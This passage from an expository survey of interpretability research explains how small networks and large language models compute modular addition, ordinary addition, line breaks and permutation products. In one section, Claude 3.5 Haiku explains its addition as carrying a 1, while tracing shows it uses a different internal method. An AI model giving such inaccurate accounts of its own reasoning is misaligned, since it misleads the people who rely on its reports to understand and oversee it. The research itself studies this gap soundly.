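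Knowing that a network uses the Pizza therefore tells us which pairs will give it trouble. Zhong and colleagues examined a network whose three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. With a modulus of 59, the formula gives the following values for the first factor, where 1 is full strength:

| Difference between the two numbers | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
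| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

With only the first circle, the network should struggle with pairs such as 5 and 31, which differ by 26, but do much better on 5 and 15. If it had only the second circle, 5 and 15 would be hard.

Zhong and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by keeping one circle at a time and deleting the rest of the number vectors. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the formula implies. In a network with ordinary attention, which they classified as a Clock, accuracy did not depend on the difference. For each isolated circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

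The Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with one main circle and 91.4% accurate with three. It also had three other circles, which placed numbers from opposite sides of a main circle close together. With all six circles it was right every time, so the weaknesses of the separate circles don't show in the complete network's results.

### What the neurons do

Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the layer doubles the angle by running every possible input through it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), who studied networks with constant attention, objected that such a check does not explain how the layer works.

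Each neuron in these networks has a preferred angle φ on its input side. It responds according to max(0, cos(s + φ)), where s is half the angle of the sum, w(a+b)/2, and it then adds an amount proportional to cos(wc + 2φ) to the logit of each candidate c. The angle on the output side is twice the angle on the input side. The preferred angles of the neurons are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so their total comes close to an integral:

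∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full turn. Students approximate an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, and here each neuron supplies one rectangle. No single neuron contains the answer, and a list of what each one does would look like noise to a reader who didn't know that their contributions add up to an integral.

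Yip and colleagues tried every input to the main network and found that the neurons' total differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%. They also derived a guarantee from the weights alone, but it only shows that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This guarantee is better than none, but its looseness shows how much easier it is to observe that the explanation works than to prove it. Some other networks also followed the pattern less closely. Among 151 trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons, and 78 of those 100 had closely doubled angles at every main frequency.

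Yip and colleagues also solved a puzzle about the outputs. The complete logits of their supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98% of the variance explained compared with 86%. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the extra term favours the right answer where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues derived a term of the same form for their three further circles. These terms can compensate for a Pizza network's weak spots so well that its logits look like a Clock's, which means the logits alone are not a reliable guide to the method the network uses.

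### One algorithm or two?

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the difference between the Clock and the Pizza is smaller than it seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

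On this view, each frequency gives an approximate remainder. At a modulus of 113, frequency 14 gives the right answer the highest score and gives progressively lower scores to numbers 8, 16 and 24 away from it. Another frequency favours a different set of numbers, and the right answer is the one that scores well in all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if frequencies are chosen at random, the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score clearly above the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They find the same slow growth in trained networks. This helps explain why a handful of frequencies is enough.

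The description is brief and covers many designs, but it leaves out how a network combines its two inputs. We still need the more detailed account to predict that 5 and 31 are a hard pair for one circle of the Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, does not arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the neurons in one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs formed the filled disc expected from averaging two points on a circle, whereas a Clock would produce only the rim. The neurons of both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal, a pattern that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

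Zhong and colleagues sorted networks mainly by their logits, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the neurons' inputs. Both observations could be correct, since Yip and colleagues showed that a Pizza computation can end in Clock-like logits. But they showed this only for constant attention, and Nanda and colleagues found that two attention heads in their network multiplied waves together, which the Pizza does not need to do. It therefore seems to be an open question which method networks with ordinary attention use, even though people can follow every method the researchers have proposed.

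### How complete is the understanding?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found "completely understandable". The four tests of insight largely support this, although understanding the algorithm is not quite the same as understanding the network.

The account does well on prediction, since we can use it to work out which pairs a Pizza circle will confuse and which frequencies the network can do without. These predictions have little practical use, because a computer can run all 12,769 pairs almost at once, but they are a good check on whether the account is true. The account does even better on intervention, since the ablations had the effects it implied.

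The account is also brief. One formula with five frequencies and five strengths replaces about 226,000 weights and explains all but 5% of the variance in the logits. The description of the MLP layer was less satisfactory until Yip and colleagues found the integral, because the alternative was to list the layer's output for every input.

The reasons are unusually good because the trigonometric identities prove that the method gives the right answer for every pair, including untested ones, and the geometry of opposite points explains where the Pizza algorithm performs worse. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku do not provide such a proof.

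It is less clear why training leads to this method. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, claim a "full mechanistic interpretation" of simple two-layer networks without attention. In their analysis, frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) states that earlier work had not fully explained why training on these sums produces waves at all.

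McCracken and colleagues also point out that networks with one hidden layer learn every possible frequency if they receive each number in a fixed form, but only a handful if they can learn their own vectors for the numbers. The team doesn't know why, and asks whether these networks are learning something that everyone has missed. So a person can understand the algorithm completely and still have unanswered questions about the networks that use it.

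Adding numbers on a circle, like recognising a fish by the fingers that hold it, is a method people can understand even though they wouldn't use it. Nobody adds 58 and 77 by multiplying cosines at five frequencies, and hardly anyone would think of averaging two points on a circle and doubling the angle. But a reader who remembers some school trigonometry can follow both methods and check them by hand.

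However, this is one task, and its mathematics was already well known. Researchers who saw waves in the weights could use Fourier analysis, which was about two centuries old, and knew which identities to look for. If a network relied on mathematics that nobody had developed, its weights might be just as orderly without anyone recognising the order. Even closely related tasks can be harder. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) predicts that exact analysis of other modular operations will be difficult, because not all of them have a known formula of this kind. Researchers have also proposed rival accounts of how networks multiply the elements of more complicated groups.

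Even for modular addition, researchers understand only some of the networks they have trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict criterion for a circular arrangement of numbers, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those to future work.

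The network is also tiny and performs only one task. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that bigger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Trigonometric features also appear in language models trained on ordinary text, but there they share the weights with everything else the model has learned.

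## How do language models add numbers, and what do the discovered parts predict?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds with weights that also do many other jobs, so researchers can't work out its method directly from the weights the way they did for the small networks trained on modular addition. Anthropic's team instead used features and attribution graphs to trace the method.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues plotted each feature's activity at the "=" sign on a grid to see what the feature responds to. The grid covers all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. Pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal, so a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature that is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 appears as regularly spaced dots.

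The attribution graph for 36+59 has a rough path, an exact path and one of intermediate precision. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, features for the last digits activate one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates "the sum ends in 5". The paths meet in features that make the model more likely to output 95.

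This combination works because numbers ending in the same digit are at least ten apart. If the last digit is right, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the right answer. With a last digit of 5, an estimate of 92 gives 95, but an estimate of 89, which is 6 too low, would give 85. So if only the rough path fails, the answer should be off by a multiple of ten, while a failure of the exact path should give an answer in roughly the right range with the wrong last digit.

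The team's diagram correctly implied which path their interventions would break and that the answer would stay in the nineties, but it could not reliably predict which wrong answer the model would give. When they set the features for a last digit of 6 to the negative of their normal activity, the rest of the exact path weakened and the rough path stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as we would expect if it had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a last digit of 9, the model answered 91, although 6 plus 6 would give a last digit of 2. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

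The team can also explain why the model needs a step for "6 plus 9" before it gets to "ends in 5". A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and is active only if the total is positive. Write t(x, y) for its total when the numbers are x and y. If each number contributes separately, then

t(1, 4) + t(2, 3) = t(1, 3) + t(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that is active for 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which don't make 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the separate numbers, so the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations. Lindsey and colleagues compare these to the addition table for single digits that many people know by heart.

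The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a list of references to the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the labels imply. It would be hard to guess from the sum 36+59 that the same feature helps to date journal articles, and the team does not explain how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.

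The model gives a different account of how it adds. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it what 36+59 is and then how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer prompt and found the same features as before. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that gives it no access to the method. Someone who believed the description would look inside the model for a carried 1, which the team did not find.

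### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study had found something similar to the work on Claude by examining neurons instead of features. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether four open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3) had learned a general algorithm for arithmetic or had memorised answers. They concluded that the models do something in between. On their account, the models use a bag of heuristics, meaning many simple, separately learned rules whose combined contributions determine the answer, with no single overall procedure.

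The researchers began with activation patching. For example, they ran a model on "226−68=" but replaced the activity of one attention head or MLP layer with its activity on "21+17=". If this made 38 more likely and 158 less likely, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, which the paper describes in most detail, very few attention heads mattered, and each of them copied information from one number, or from the operator, to the last position. Most MLP layers mattered. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal activity, and these succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. So the model seemed to compute the answer in the second half of its MLP layers.

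Next, they replaced everything outside the proposed circuit with its average activity and calculated faithfulness as

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means that every component is set to its average activity. The result averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six attention heads, while multiplication needed 20 and reached only 0.90.

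NL equals 1 only when the right answer has the highest logit, so a value below 1 means that for some prompts the circuit alone puts another token first. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right. The circuit still contains every MLP layer, and those layers hold most of the model's weights.

Analysing individual neurons gave the team a much smaller description. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness. Different operations relied on partly different neurons. For any two operations, on average 54% of the neurons important to either were important to both. The team therefore treated each operation as having its own circuit of 3,200 neurons, 200 in each of 16 layers.

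The team plotted these neurons' activity, found patterns that people could name, and sorted them into types. Some neurons respond when an input number or the result is in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder after division, or has certain digits in certain places. Others respond when the two input numbers are the same, and some division neurons favour a small set of unrelated results. One subtraction neuron favours results divisible by 8, such as 192 and 384, which is a clear rule even though hardly anyone would use it to subtract.

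For 226−68, the team found a neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. This neuron does not distinguish 158 from 157. The table below combines it with two rules invented for illustration, both of kinds the paper lists, and gives each rule one vote.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 (real neuron) | Ends in 8 (illustrative) | Remainder 5 when divided by 9 (illustrative) | Votes |
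|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 167 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 248 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | 1 |

No single rule gives the answer, but 158 scores highest because it is the only number that satisfies all three. If we removed the neurons for "ends in 8", 158 would tie with 167 and 176. The real model has many more rules, and they affect the scores by different amounts.

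An automatic procedure matched neurons to rules. For a rule that covers k prompts, it took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active (or, for some rules, contributed most to the right answer) and accepted the match if at least 60% of them fitted the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The standard is fairly loose, because the candidates include 83 remainder rules for the result alone and a neuron can match a rule without responding to many of the prompts the rule covers. The unmatched neurons also affected the answers, but the researchers could not clearly identify what they respond to.

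### What happened when the researchers removed rules

If the labels are right, silencing a rule's neurons should mostly reduce accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule on 100 prompts that it covered and 100 that it did not, all of which the model normally got right. Silencing the rule's neurons lowered accuracy on the covered prompts by an average of 29 points from 95%, and by less on the others. The researchers think accuracy did not fall further because many neurons do not respond to some of the prompts that their label covers, and because other rules still contribute to the right answer.

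In a second experiment, they worked out which rules a prompt should rely on and silenced the neurons that fitted those rules best. This reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons belonging to irrelevant rules. In Pythia, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. A person can therefore use the labels to predict which neurons matter for a sum before running the experiment. However, the team used the correct result to choose the rules, since a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" can't be matched to a prompt without it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the labels can predict what the model will answer.

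The rules were less useful for explaining mistakes. Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right for numbers up to 300, but only 84% of multiplications. The researchers first suspected that the model fails when too few rules apply, so they compared 50 prompts that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average. The total amount that these neurons added to the logit of the right answer also differed slightly between the two groups, but we can only find that amount by running the model and measuring how active each neuron is. Someone who had only the list of rules and counted how many applied would tend to expect more failures among the prompts that the model got right.

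Two of the four models were poor at arithmetic. GPT-J got 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right, and Pythia got 30% and 4%. Because the team mostly studied prompts that the models answered correctly, the rules for these two models explain a minority of their behaviour on addition and subtraction.

### Waves and helices

A third line of work describes the same kind of model in terms of waves. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, further trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it was 99.74% accurate. They read off the model's best guess after each layer and found that it approached the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the guess was often within 10 of the right answer but seldom exactly right.

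They then treated the logits for all possible answers as a curve and split it into waves, much as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", the sum of the five strongest waves is highest at the right answer, 108. The long waves are high for all numbers near 108, and the short ones distinguish between those numbers. For example, a wave that repeats every two numbers is higher at 108 than at 107 and 109 because 108 is even. The long waves don't have to peak exactly at 108, for the same reason that Claude's estimate of 92 doesn't have to be exact.

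Zhou and colleagues found that the short waves depend on training with ordinary text. A model of the same design, trained from random weights on sums alone, used only the long waves and was less accurate. When they gave it the number vectors from a model trained on text, it reached perfect accuracy on the test sums. So at least part of the method comes from how numbers appear in writing.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without any further training. They propose that these models represent each number by its size and its position on four circles, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Size and one circle together would form a helix, the shape of a spring, and the researchers use the same name for the version with four circles. To add two numbers, the models are supposed to add up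 their turns, as in the Clock algorithm described earlier. For 36+59, the positions in fractions of a turn are:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum, without full turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 numbers | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 10 numbers | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| 100 numbers | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 |

The last column shows the position of 95 on each circle. The circle that repeats every ten numbers represents the last digit, while the one that repeats every hundred locates the answer less precisely, because neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. These periods suit numbers written in base ten, unlike the frequencies in the small networks for modular addition.

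To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then patched in the model's activity for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. Patching in only the part of the activity that the helix captures raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. Patching in a description with the same number of dimensions, chosen to capture as much variation in the activity as possible, gave a rise of 6.13. So the helix keeps most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It gave less of the full effect on other tasks, about 66% for multiplying by 1.5 and 68% for solving an equation such as x−36=0. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may represent numbers in additional ways for such tasks.

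In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, a+b, and later layers convert that into logits. The researchers treat the helix for a+b as strong evidence that the models use the Clock in particular, but this is less certain, because a model could also produce waves of a+b by the Pizza method.

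### One mechanism or three?

Rules and waves sound like rival explanations, but the same neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose the model's activity already contains a wave that repeats every ten numbers and peaks when the sum s ends in 5, and that an imaginary neuron computes

max(0, cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

When s ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's activity is 0.1. For any other last digit, the cosine is at most 0.81, so the neuron is inactive. Researchers could describe this neuron either as a wave with a cut-off or as the rule "the sum ends in 5". A longer wave similarly gives a rule about a range of results. Anthropic's researchers see a similar overlap and describe their rough and exact paths as low- and high-precision versions of the calculations on circles.

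The overlap is only partial, because Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and these don't correspond to a simple wave. Nikankin and colleagues also regard the waves as part of a larger collection, since they found many other kinds of rule across the four operations.

The accounts also differ on which components compute which parts of the answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders to attention and the approximate size to the MLP layers. Removing the short waves from their model's MLP layers did not hurt its performance. But in Llama 3 8B, the important attention heads only move the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP neurons apply the rules about remainders. The simplest explanation is that the models differ, especially since Zhou and colleagues had trained theirs further on sums, but none of the studies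 described here tested this by applying both methods to the same model.

A more basic disagreement is whether the models have a procedure at all. If a model really adds by combining turns around circles, one short description covers every pair of numbers, and any errors should come from imprecision. If it relies on separately learned rules, it may lack good rules for some pairs. Both accounts may be true of different stages, with the circles explaining how the model represents numbers and obtains their sum, and the rules explaining how it converts this into a choice among tokens. The evidence fits this combination reasonably well, but finding waves in a model is weak support for it. *Convergent Evolution*, a 2026 paper on how language models represent numbers, reports that all of them have waves, but that only some data, designs and training methods produce an arrangement that lets a simple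 linear rule sort numbers into groups.

All of these accounts leave a lot out. The rules don't fully explain how each neuron gets its inputs, and the helix misses part of the effect even for addition. The diagrams for Claude contain unexplained error terms and don't explain why the attention heads attend to the positions they do.

### Do the neurons keep their roles?

The same sum can be written in symbols, in computer code or as a short story about apples. If a rule is a real part of how a model adds, we would hope its label holds in all three formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this on three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer in each format, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

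The team found a compact group of shared neurons. In the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, once the group was large enough, while removing them quickly damaged it. The team also took problems that the model solved in code or words but failed as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

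Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The neurons are in layers where the model is already forming the answer in the successful run, so copying their activity from that run may largely copy the answer itself. In that case, the repairs would show that the formats use the same neurons to output the answer, but not why the model failed in one format.

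According to the paper's abstract, shared neurons "consistently belong to the same heuristic families across formats", where a family is a type of rule, such as one about the range of the result. But only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. This measure is strict, because a neuron can belong to several families and a single difference counts as a mismatch. A more lenient measure of overlap between two formats averaged 0.75 out of 1, well above chance. So a label worked out from bare sums is a useful but often incomplete first guess about what the neuron does in a word problem.

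We also can't predict from the labels which format a model will answer most accurately. For multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama 3 8B got 75.4% right when they were written as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. The smallest model got 21.0% right as symbols and 73.3% as code.

All three models belong to the Llama 3 family, so the study doesn't establish that newer models work the same way. The 2024 findings are about models from 2021 to 2024 that read a number such as 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues expect that models that read one digit at a time might give different results, since the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits. Current commercial models often pass long calculations to a separate program, in which case no set of neurons inside the model explains the answer.

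### Predicting errors

Researchers can use these accounts to predict what kinds of mistakes a model will make. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites a finding by Levy and Geva that models have separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, which would explain why they often get a single digit wrong. If a model calculated the number as one quantity, a small error would usually produce a nearby number, such as 351 instead of 349. With separate groups, an error in the tens could turn 349 into 379.

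*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes another explanation, which Wen and colleagues proposed for errors in adding long numbers. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model estimates how much the columns on the right will contribute to the next one, then rounds down to get the carry. In 36+63, the units add up to 9, just short of a carry, so a little noise could produce a false carry and turn 99 into 109. The same noise should not cause an error in 31+62, where the units add up to only 3. They found that errors in adding ten-digit numbers clustered where the estimate was close to a boundary and were often off by one.

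Bolton and colleagues tested this explanation on 16,991 multiplication problems with five small models and found that it didn't work. For products of two-digit numbers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, the best version of the theory fitted worse than assuming a constant error rate. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. For example, the model might write 4 or 8 in place of 6, but rarely 5 or 7.

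This is what we might expect if a model keeps track of odd and even separately from the exact digit, as the wave-based accounts suggest. But Bolton and colleagues found the pattern by looking at answers, and they propose future work to test whether a separate signal for odd and even causes it. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and small Llama and Gemma models were at chance. The Llama and Gemma models were also much less accurate overall, which may have hidden the pattern. An explanation based on waves that are present in all language models would have to account for this difference.

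Predictions about interventions have been more successful, whether or not the model's method is human-like. In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as a person would. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced something other than a capital. Both results follow from the features' labels. The paths for 36+59 are much less like what a person does on paper, but replacing 6 plus 9 with 9 plus 9 inside the model changed the date of the *Polymer* article just as predictably as replacing Texas with California changed the capital.

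### Why would this set of rules be enough?

Explaining why a particular collection of rules gives right answers is much harder. For the networks that do modular addition, a trigonometric identity explains why the method works for every pair of numbers. Claude's two paths have a partial explanation of this kind, because an exact last digit and an estimate less than 5 away from the sum always determine the answer. The team traced how the estimate arises for particular prompts, but did not prove that it is always that close.

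For a large bag of heuristics, even the partial reason is missing. Nikankin and colleagues compare their models with one trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers describe that model as using many heuristics too. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The board has 64 squares, so someone who knows the position can list every local pattern that makes a move legal and check that the list is complete. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics can be enough for such a game, whereas no heuristic is likely to work for every result in arithmetic.

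Their study of training shows how the collection of rules grows but not why it would be complete. They followed Pythia from 23,000 training steps, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually, and Pythia didn't seem to use a different method earlier. At each stage, the rules that remained at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed. Training evidently kept the rules that helped, but those rules need not cover every case, and Pythia still got most additions wrong.

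There are 90,601 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 300. A computer can run Llama 3 8B on all of them and find the roughly 3% that the model gets wrong. To predict those errors from the rules, a person would need to know how much each rule contributes to the score of each candidate answer, and adding up those contributions means repeating much of the model's computation.

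## Can the same computation look opaque in one decomposition and clear in another?

If a person has to repeat much of a model's computation to use a list of rules, the computation may have no shorter description, or the list may be a clumsy description of something simpler. Researchers at Anthropic found a simpler description when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text.

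### Counting characters on a curve

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model continuing such a document has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. The unfinished last line read "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

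A person can see when a line is nearly full. The model only receives a list of tokens, which don't come with their lengths. It has to work out how many characters the line contains, how wide the lines in this document are, and how long the next word will be.

The team started with features, ten of which track the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Other features track the line width, the number of characters remaining and whether the next word will fit. An attribution graph shows how these features activate one another on the aluminium passage.

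The team then averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a single twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The position along the curve gives the count, and each of the ten features covers one stretch of the curve.

The curve bends through a few dimensions, which keeps the 150 counts apart. On a straight line, they would either be so close together that the model would confuse them or spread over a range too large for a transformer to handle well. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

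The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. To see why, imagine that the model places both on a circle, with the count i at angle wi and the width k at angle wk. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle wε, so that its score for the previous line break is proportional to

cos(w(k − i − ε))

The head's response is highest when the line has ε characters left. If ε is 5, the head responds most strongly at 45 characters in a 50-character line and at 75 characters in an 80-character line. If the model stored the character count and the line width as lengths along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product i × k has no peak near the end of the text line.

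The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. They measured how closely the directions for counts and widths match, on a scale where 1 means identical. Before the head's rotation, the best matches are only about 0.25. Afterwards, each count matches a slightly larger width almost perfectly.

One head can't distinguish all the distances that matter, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model distinguishes them by adding up the outputs of several heads with different offsets. After finding one of these heads, the team correctly predicted that there would be others.

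The last step compares the space left with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, given one place where the line ends and one where it continues, this boundary ranks the first higher 91% of the time.

To test their account, Gurnee and colleagues moved the model's position on the curve to that of a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also removed the six dimensions, which did much more harm where the next token was a line break than elsewhere.

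They also used the account to find a failure. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium passage, without changing the length of the lines, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they inserted had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were also related to code. Someone who knew only that the model counts characters would have no reason to expect code symbols to have this effect.

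The feature description is accurate but longer than necessary. Suppose ten features represent the count and another ten the line width. A list of how a head compares them would have 100 entries, one for each pair, while the geometric description uses a single rotation. The team calls the extra length a "complexity tax".

The geometric description took a lot of work, and it was possible because Gurnee and colleagues knew which quantity to plot. They relied entirely on features for the steps that lead the model to expect the word "aluminum". The geometric description of how the model produces the count is also still long. Five heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and correct it for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer then refine the total. Gurnee and colleagues call this the most complicated mechanism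 in their study.

Before they looked at features, the team had tried to find the mechanism by patching and by training simple classifiers, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the count and the line width. Even a good result could mislead them. A straight-line fit explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, although the model doesn't store the count on a straight line. If the team had given up then, they might have concluded that the computation was too tangled to understand. So when one decomposition gives no insight, that is weak evidence that no other decomposition would.

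### Two accounts of the same multiplication

The features and the curve describe the same thing at different lengths. It is less clear whether the same is true of two accounts of how small networks combine permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects).

The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The rule must also be associative, meaning that when three elements are combined in a given order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. Addition modulo 113 is another example. To combine two permutations, we carry out one after the other, and the order matters. A network that learns this task has to fill in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses a set-up from an earlier study, in which the network trains on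 a random 40% of the entries and must predict the other 8,640.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain such networks by representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes the elements of a group as matrices, or grids of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their combination. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them in its MLP layer, and gives each candidate answer c the score

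tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and tr means the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

For the simplest 5-by-5 matrices, this sum is the number of the five objects that c and ab send to the same place. The right answer scores 5 and a wrong answer scores at most 3, because two permutations that agree about four objects also agree about the fifth.

The main network in the study uses two representations. One, called "standard", gives this count minus one. The other, called "sign", gives 1 if c and ab are both even or both odd, and −1 otherwise. A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps. If the two representations had equal weight, the right answer would score 4 + 1 = 5. A wrong answer that agrees about three objects differs from the right one by one swap, so it would score 2 − 1 = 1. The highest-scoring wrong answers, which agree about two objects, would score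 1 + 1 = 2.

The evidence for this account is fairly strong. The two representations explain 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduces the loss by 70%. The network's learned vectors for the permutations also consist almost entirely of these two representations.

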